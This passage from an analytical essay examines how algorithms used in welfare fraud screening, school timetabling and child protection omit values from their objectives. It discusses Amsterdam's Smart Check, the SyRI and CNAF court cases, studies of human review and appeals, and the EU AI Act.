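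An imperfect model cannot satisfy all four measures when one group has more errors than the other. These figures imply that city staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones to need investigating. If the city had met its chosen goal exactly and wrongly flagged 15% of each group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a blameless Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless.

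The city first tested the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

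To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to the rest. It did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigating. This made the model less likely to associate errors with features common among non-Western applicants. Reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

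But the correction covered only nationality. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened this gap, the second measure in the table. The city had not checked for this gap, so fairness to parents was an omitted value in the repaired model.

Between June and August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

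The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 people, drawn from equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean 55 women and 45 men. A hundred coin tosses often give a split that uneven.

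The project team wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

People who worked on or studied the project disagree about what went wrong. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on caseworker bias but has postponed it several times.

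Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the city used every recommended tool on a fundamentally bad idea. He had warned that equal results by nationality could still hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women. He asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council that opposed the project, agrees that the caseworkers' process discriminates and says the council had always argued this.

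Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the pilot did not make the screening fair. But bias among caseworkers is a weak argument for Smart Check, because the model also failed at its main task. It would have put more people through investigations without finding errors at a noticeably higher rate, which would have been a good reason to stop the pilot even if the model had treated every group alike. The comparison with caseworkers is rough, however. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

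### Boston's school timetable

Boston's plan for new school start times had several objectives from the beginning, so it is a useful test of whether adding objectives solves the problem. In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition the city's schools held to redesign their bus system. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman quotes an MIT colleague's list of what the timetable took into account: teenagers' sleep, getting young children home before dark, special needs, cost and equity.

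The plan did well by several of these measures. About 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular time. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students did, the highest share of any of these groups. The new start times would also have saved up to $15 million.

But the plan changed 84% of start times, in some cases from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents said it would disrupt their work and make them pay for more after-school care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it, and two civil rights organisations, including the NAACP, opposed it because low-income families would find it hardest to adjust. On 22 December 2017 the superintendent dropped the new start times, writing that they had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start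 Times* (2017). The district kept the team's new bus routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

The measure of equity also concealed the fact that more young Black and Latino children would have had to start school early. Under the old timetable, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). The plan would have eliminated the gap by raising the figure to just under half for every group. Officials had moved elementary schools earlier to keep transport costs down while high schools started later.

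Perhaps the plan only needed one more objective. Goodman suggests that the team could have rerun the model with more weight on stability, particularly for families with children at different schools. The new plan would have been less equitable but might have won more support.

Adding stability to the objective would have required knowing how much it mattered to families, which the consultation had not found out. The consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, but it did not effectively show families how their own children's schedules would change. A parent can sincerely support more sleep for teenagers and lower bus costs, then decide on seeing a 7:15 start that neither is worth it. Lindblom argued that administrators, too, discover their preferences when faced with specific choices.

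### Showing San Francisco the alternatives

Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had worked on the Boston plan as doctoral students, later tried a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. Their study, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describes software fast enough for policymakers to explore many timetables themselves. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), district leaders could look through thousands of near-optimal schedules and see how each affected transport costs, community preferences and existing routines.

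San Francisco changed the times of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year on transport. In a survey the following year of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes. San Francisco changed the times of a larger share of its schools than Boston had proposed to, so the number of changes alone cannot explain why the two plans were received so differently.

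The interactive software may explain part of the difference, but a comparison of two cities cannot show how much. Darden School of Business' *Optimization for School Schedules* mentions a law that made it harder for San Francisco to keep its old times. The survey also took place after families there had lived with the new times for a while, whereas Boston's parents were reacting to a proposal. Still, San Francisco did change its timetable, and the researchers describe it as the first American school district to do so on the basis of optimisation.

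### When nobody knows what is missing

A price, a limit or a menu of timetables can include only values that somebody has thought of. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proposes a method for limiting the damage when an objective is wrong in some unknown way.

They start from an existing way of making decisions and assume that, under those decisions, the proxy has a correlation of *r* with the true goal. Many possible goals would fit that description. They train the system to do as well as possible on whichever of them is least favourable to it. They prove that the improvement in the true goal over existing practice is then at least

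*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *P*²)

*P* is the gain on the proxy, and *D* measures how much the new decisions differ from the old ones. Gains are in standard deviations, which put the proxy and the goal on the same scale.

Suppose *r* is 0.8. If the new system gains 1 on the proxy and *D* is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it gains 1.5 but *D* rises to 6.25, the guarantee is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The gain on the proxy is half as large again, but the true goal may not have improved at all. A system trained in this way would stop at the first point.

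The researchers tested the method in five simulations, including traffic control, pandemic policy and blood sugar control. In the blood sugar simulation, the proxy was the expected cost of a patient's care and the true goal was healthy blood sugar. The new method had better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from existing practice. Because the new method is trained for the worst case, this comparison was the most likely to favour it. On the true goals, it was competitive with the alternatives but not clearly better. Some of its advantage came from estimating more carefully how far the new decisions departed from the old ones, and the same change also improved ORPO's worst-case results.

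The guarantee depends on *r*, which users must guess because they cannot observe the true goal. In the experiments, the researchers chose values from 0.3 to 0.9. The guarantee also does not cover situations that never arise under existing practice. A second version of the method can show which features of the goal are most at risk, but an expert must first choose the features, and this version's advantage shrinks if they choose badly. Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only an improvement on existing practice. In Amsterdam, the baseline would have been caseworkers who wrongly flagged women more often than men.

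### Revising the objective as results come in

People can also repair an objective while the system is running. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed two ways to do this in the model behind their website example. In that model, four attributes share a limited resource (their squares can add up to at most 100), and the proxy includes only two of them, revenue and engagement quality.

The first approach is to hold everything outside the proxy fixed. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else gets worse. But if the site starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement quality cannot rise. A site that starts at 2, 2, 4 and 4 has unused resources. Its revenue and engagement quality can rise to about 5.8 each, which takes utility from 12 to 19.7, compared with 14.1 without the restriction. Holding other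 values fixed therefore works best in an organisation that has been wasting resources. It is hard to do, because a real system would have to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things.

The second is to stop at regular intervals, look at the results and choose a new proxy. The designers can reach the best possible outcome if, in each round, they pick the attribute where a little more of the resource would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, let the machine trade one against the other, and hold all the other attributes fixed.

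| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After trading diversity for revenue | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After trading well-being for engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The site ends at its best state even though no round uses an objective that includes everything people value. At each review, the designers must know how much every attribute matters, including community well-being, which is the hardest to measure. If they revise the proxy without holding the other attributes fixed, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result guarantees some improvement but not the best outcome. Even that guarantee requires that the machine change the world slowly enough for people to react, and that people remain able to change its objective or switch it off.

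HMRC moved too fast with its Child Benefit checks to meet the first of these requirements. Amsterdam came closer because it tried its model on a limited number of applications, had decided beforehand to count the people the model wrongly flagged, and could hand the work back to its caseworkers.

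## Human review, appeal and law as limits on the objective

An agency that can't agree on a better objective can keep the old one and restrict how people use the results. It can have an official approve each decision, or give people reasons and a right to appeal. Courts and legislatures can also restrict the system from outside. Some of these checks bring an omitted value back into the decision, as when an official spares a family a pointless investigation. Others only reveal that the system omits the value, and somebody else then has to act.

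### Do reviewers correct the right scores?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for human review. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. An agency can escape such a rule by having an employee click "approve". Others let officials depart from the algorithm's recommendation, or require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word.

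Letting reviewers overrule a model's scores helps only if they overrule the scores that are wrong. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 people, 20 of whom committed fraud, and two reviewers each clear half of the list.

| | Honest people cleared | Fraudsters cleared | Precision among the 50 who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who spots mistakes | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 36% |
| Reviewer who guesses | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% |

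Some European guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign of genuine review. Both reviewers would pass that test, although the second does not make the list more accurate.

Experiments suggest that many reviewers resemble the second one. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people an online prediction task with a recommendation from an algorithm or another person. Participants who could adjust the recommendation were less likely to do so when it was least accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. In a trial, real judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time. Neither figure shows whether people were right to follow or ignore the advice.

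Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more by picking people who had done well at mental arithmetic or had repaid money in a game. One group decided alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of model had produced their grades.

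The professionals followed the discriminatory generic model as readily as the fair one. Without a model, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men with the generic one. They followed neither model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. They therefore took on some of the generic model's bias but gained little from its accuracy.

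In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This is a problem for using human review to restore a value left out of the objective, because the reviewer usually works for the institution that left it out.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Green cites London police officers who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Risk scores also led people in simulated cases to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, so a score can make people give even less weight to a value it omits. The doctors in the health-cost study corrected very little of the score's bias.

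*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child protection workers in the United States who take calls about possible abuse, during a period when a software fault caused their risk tool to show some wrong scores. The workers overruled many of the recommendations based on those scores, although most of the errors were mild.

### A trial in child protection

The best evidence that people can add something to a score comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in one American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score, but consulted it in at least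 73% of these decisions.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, though the teams investigated about 30% of families either way. The teams did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could consider what had changed and whether a visit would help. The model predicted risk, but its label left out the likely benefit of acting, which the workers judged themselves.

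The tool also seems to have corrected a racial disparity in the workers' decisions. Without it, they investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors, but with it they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so this result is less certain.

The trial compared people who made decisions with a score to people who made them without one, so it shows the value of adding a model to human judgement. Human review laws are based on the reverse assumption, that adding a person improves a model. Grimon and Mills could only estimate how the model would have done alone, and by their estimates the combination does better. The study is part of a research programme co-led by the tool's main developer, though the hospital records it used came from outside the agency.

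Conditions in the county favoured good review because the workers discussed each case as a group and knew what the caller had just alleged, which was information the model didn't have. A benefits clerk who sees only the records behind the score, or who is told to suspend payment first, can add much less. One useful safeguard in the UK's model for Universal Credit advances is that the employee who reviews a request doesn't know that a model picked it, and so can't defer to the score.

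### What an appeal costs, and who pays

An appeal can correct a mistake that a reviewer missed, but only if the person hears about the decision, understands it and has the time to fight it. Many people never appeal. In the earlier figures, for example, patients appealed against only 18% of the refusals of nursing facility care. Green objects that a right to human review after a decision relies on people who have already been harmed to ask for it, and many don't know they can.

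When people do appeal, the agency has to bear some of the cost of its mistakes. In the earlier fraud example, an investigation could save £3,000 (*A*) and cost £150 in staff time (*c*). Suppose a share *a* of wrongly accused people appeal, and each fair hearing costs the agency *k*. If *p* is the chance of fraud, an agency that cares only about money should now investigate when

*pA* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*ak*

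This is the earlier rule with *ak* in place of *h*, the burden on an honest person. If a hearing costs £500 and every wrongly accused person appeals, the agency should investigate only claims with more than about a 19% chance of fraud, the same cut-off as when it counted a £500 burden directly. If only 18% appeal, the cut-off falls to about 8%, close to the 5% that applies when nobody appeals. Appeals therefore restore the omitted burden to the agency's calculation roughly in proportion to the share of wrongly accused people who appeal.

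*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that real appeals remove much of the reason to automate. People need to see their data and an explanation of the model, and someone has to review each case. This work requires staff, which reduces the savings developers promise from employing fewer people. None of the eight systems in the paper seemed to offer a satisfactory way to challenge a decision. Narayanan goes further in his later essay and treats the lack of such protections, rather than bias, as the root cause of one large group of harms, especially in welfare fraud detection.

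How well an appeal protects people also depends on whether payments continue during the dispute. Suppose an agency doubts the claims of 100 people who each receive £100 a week, 80 of them honest, and takes eight weeks to settle their cases. If it stops paying first, the honest people go without a total of £64,000 in the meantime. If it keeps paying, it risks losing £16,000 to the other 20. Stopping payments first also removes the agency's financial reason to settle the cases quickly.

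In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that people have a right to a hearing before the government reduces their benefits. Gilman considers hearings vital but says they are almost useless when nobody can explain how the system reached its result. Each hearing also deals with only one person's case, so an agency can lose and keep making the same mistake, as happened with Robodebt. Compensation tends to arrive years after the harm.

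Negligence lawsuits could make an agency pay damages directly for that harm, *h*. In *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, Qian (2025) proposes that public authorities should owe a duty of care to people affected by their fraud algorithms. Qian draws on two English cases from the 1970s. In one, judges separated a policy, which they would not second-guess, from its operation, in which officials had to take reasonable care. In the other, they treated design as part of operation. But Robodebt's victims claimed negligence and settled before any court decided the point. Proving harm can also be hard. The UK's data protection regulator found no evidence of undue harm from benefit algorithms, although, as Qian notes, officials had wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for possible fraud or error.

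### Public records with parts missing

Since 2024 the UK government has required its departments to publish records of the algorithms they use. By April 2026 there were 125 of these records, all but nine published since the start of 2025, according to Trendall. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) withholds details in 17 fields of its record for the Universal Credit advances model, including how much data the model uses and which outside organisations share it. The DWP argues that publishing these details could help fraudsters.

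That concern is reasonable for some details, such as the exact warning signs, but nobody outside DWP can check how far it extends. Someone whose freedom of information request fails can complain to a regulator, but there is no such route for the transparency records. The duty to publish them comes from government guidance rather than law. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project sees a risk that departments are "marking their own homework".

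Even a complete record would only show that the objective had omitted a value. DWP's separate fairness assessment found that the model referred older people too often, but it was still up to DWP whether and when to correct the problem.

### The Dutch judgment on SyRI

A court can stop a system without its owner's consent. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for fraud in benefits, tax and employment. At the request of local authorities and other public bodies, a minister could combine records from benefit agencies, the tax authority and others to produce "risk reports" on people worth investigating. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), a report could lead to a check of someone's file, a home visit or a hearing to prepare sanctions.

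The government did not tell people about a report unless they asked. Most of the completed projects that used SyRI or its forerunners between 2008 and 2014 focused on particular neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two individuals went to court.

The Hague District Court based its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), on Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if a law allows it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". That requires a pressing social need, a burden proportionate to the aim, and no less intrusive way to achieve it. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need. According to NL Times' *Government's anti-fraud system an invasion of citizens' privacy, court rules*, the judge reasoned that fraud damages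 solidarity and public support for the state.

But the court found no "fair balance" between that aim and the intrusion, mainly because nobody could adequately see or verify how SyRI worked. It also warned that a system aimed at poor neighbourhoods might discriminate against people because of their income or migrant background. It declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

The proportionality test plays much the same role as *h* in the fraud formula, because it weighs the state's gain against the burden on people. A model therefore can't pass merely by being accurate. But the test doesn't put a number on that burden, and because the ruling relied so heavily on the system's secrecy, a government could publish more and try again. The ruling also applied to only one national law, and Rotterdam went on using its own welfare model until 2021.

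### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, faces a broader legal challenge over its scoring model. The model calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of over 32 million people, according to SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). SAF, a French lawyers' union, is part of a coalition asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the model. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations started the case in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026.

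CNAF had refused to release the current code because of the risk of fraud. In 2023 it handed over two old versions with parts blacked out, and a campaign group used them to simulate scores. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, a member of the group said that each additional sign of hardship raised a household's score.

CNAF published the code of a new model on 15 January 2026. It left out nationality, sex and exact address, and dropped disability benefits because they did not predict overpayments well enough. But Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* explains that receiving the minimum income benefit or the in-work benefit still raises a household's score. CNAF's reason is that these benefits depend on income that people declare every quarter, so mistakes are more common. That is probably true, but it only defends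 the model's accuracy. Under discrimination law, the aim must also justify checking poor people more often. And because the model is designed to detect overpayments, it gives no weight to people who receive too little.

CNAF also says that the model accounts for less than 1% of its checks and that an employee decides whether to go ahead, according to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles*. CNAF made 31.5 million checks in 2024, so the model could still account for up to 315,000. Having an employee decide may not protect CNAF in court. According to minutes CNAF published, its ethics committee heard that judges could treat a decision as automated if the score largely determines it, even if a person signs it off. Such a ruling would close the loophole Green describes.

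France's official rights defender has told the court that there seems to be a presumption of indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that a 2025 internal CNAF study found that the model had discriminatory effects. The coalition wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. In early 2026, the coalition expected a public hearing that spring. In November, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit over benefit checks that the police had requested.

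Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to check claims by parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act places duties on developers and users before a system is in use, whereas court cases come afterwards. Its list of "high-risk" systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, and those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Developers must manage risks, document how the system works and, under Article 14, design it so that people can oversee it. The insurance entry does not mention refusing claims. An agency might also argue that a score which only selects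 people for checks does not decide anything about their benefits.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set these rules to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Gaudeul and colleagues' results are a warning about Article 14 in particular, because the professionals in their study could see the reasons for the model's output, knew it might discriminate and were free to overrule it.

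### Should officials act on predictions about individuals at all?

Wang and colleagues doubt that such safeguards are enough. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems in which machine learning predicts an individual's future and someone acts on the prediction. They chose eight prominent examples from 387 articles and reports. These included Impact Pro, the model that predicted health costs, and a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They checked each example for seven flaws.

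Earlier sections covered several of the flaws: proxy labels, unequal errors between groups, weak appeals and people who game the measure. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For instance, setting higher bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. Models also fail when they are used on a new population. One pretrial tool overstated the danger in some places because violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common there as in its training data. The last flaw is that people's futures are hard to predict by any method.

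In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues concluded that these systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers must justify them before anyone uses them. In the 2024 version, they argue instead that the approach does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. For more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, which they blame partly on companies' secrecy. Their definition of these systems excludes Robodebt, which applied a fixed rule, and arguably most fraud models, which estimate whether a claim is false now rather than what someone will do later.

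One reply is that decisions without a model are often worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials seldom test whether their rules achieve their purpose. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and the child protection workers were less even-handed in investigating Black children when they had no score. An agency that rejects a model must still choose whom to investigate.

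Another reply is that fraud takes money from people who are entitled to it. Gilman, a strong critic of these systems, cites an official estimate that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. Honest families can also suffer from the government's reaction to fraud. After a large fraud in Minnesota, the Trump administration froze childcare and welfare funding in other states unconnected to it. But organised groups using stolen identities committed much of the unemployment fraud, which is a better argument for checking identities than for scoring claimants by their income or family life.

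Neither reply gives a reason to exempt agencies from showing that their systems work. Wang and colleagues would ask for the strongest justification where a decision imposes a burden, the consequences are severe and people have no alternative provider, all of which can apply to a benefits investigation. Green wants agencies to publish evidence that a system and its human reviewers improve decisions, and to get public approval before using it. These requirements would not necessarily amount to a ban. In Grimon and Mills's trial, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when social workers could see the score from a tool similar to Allegheny County's, which is one of the eight that Wang and colleagues criticise.
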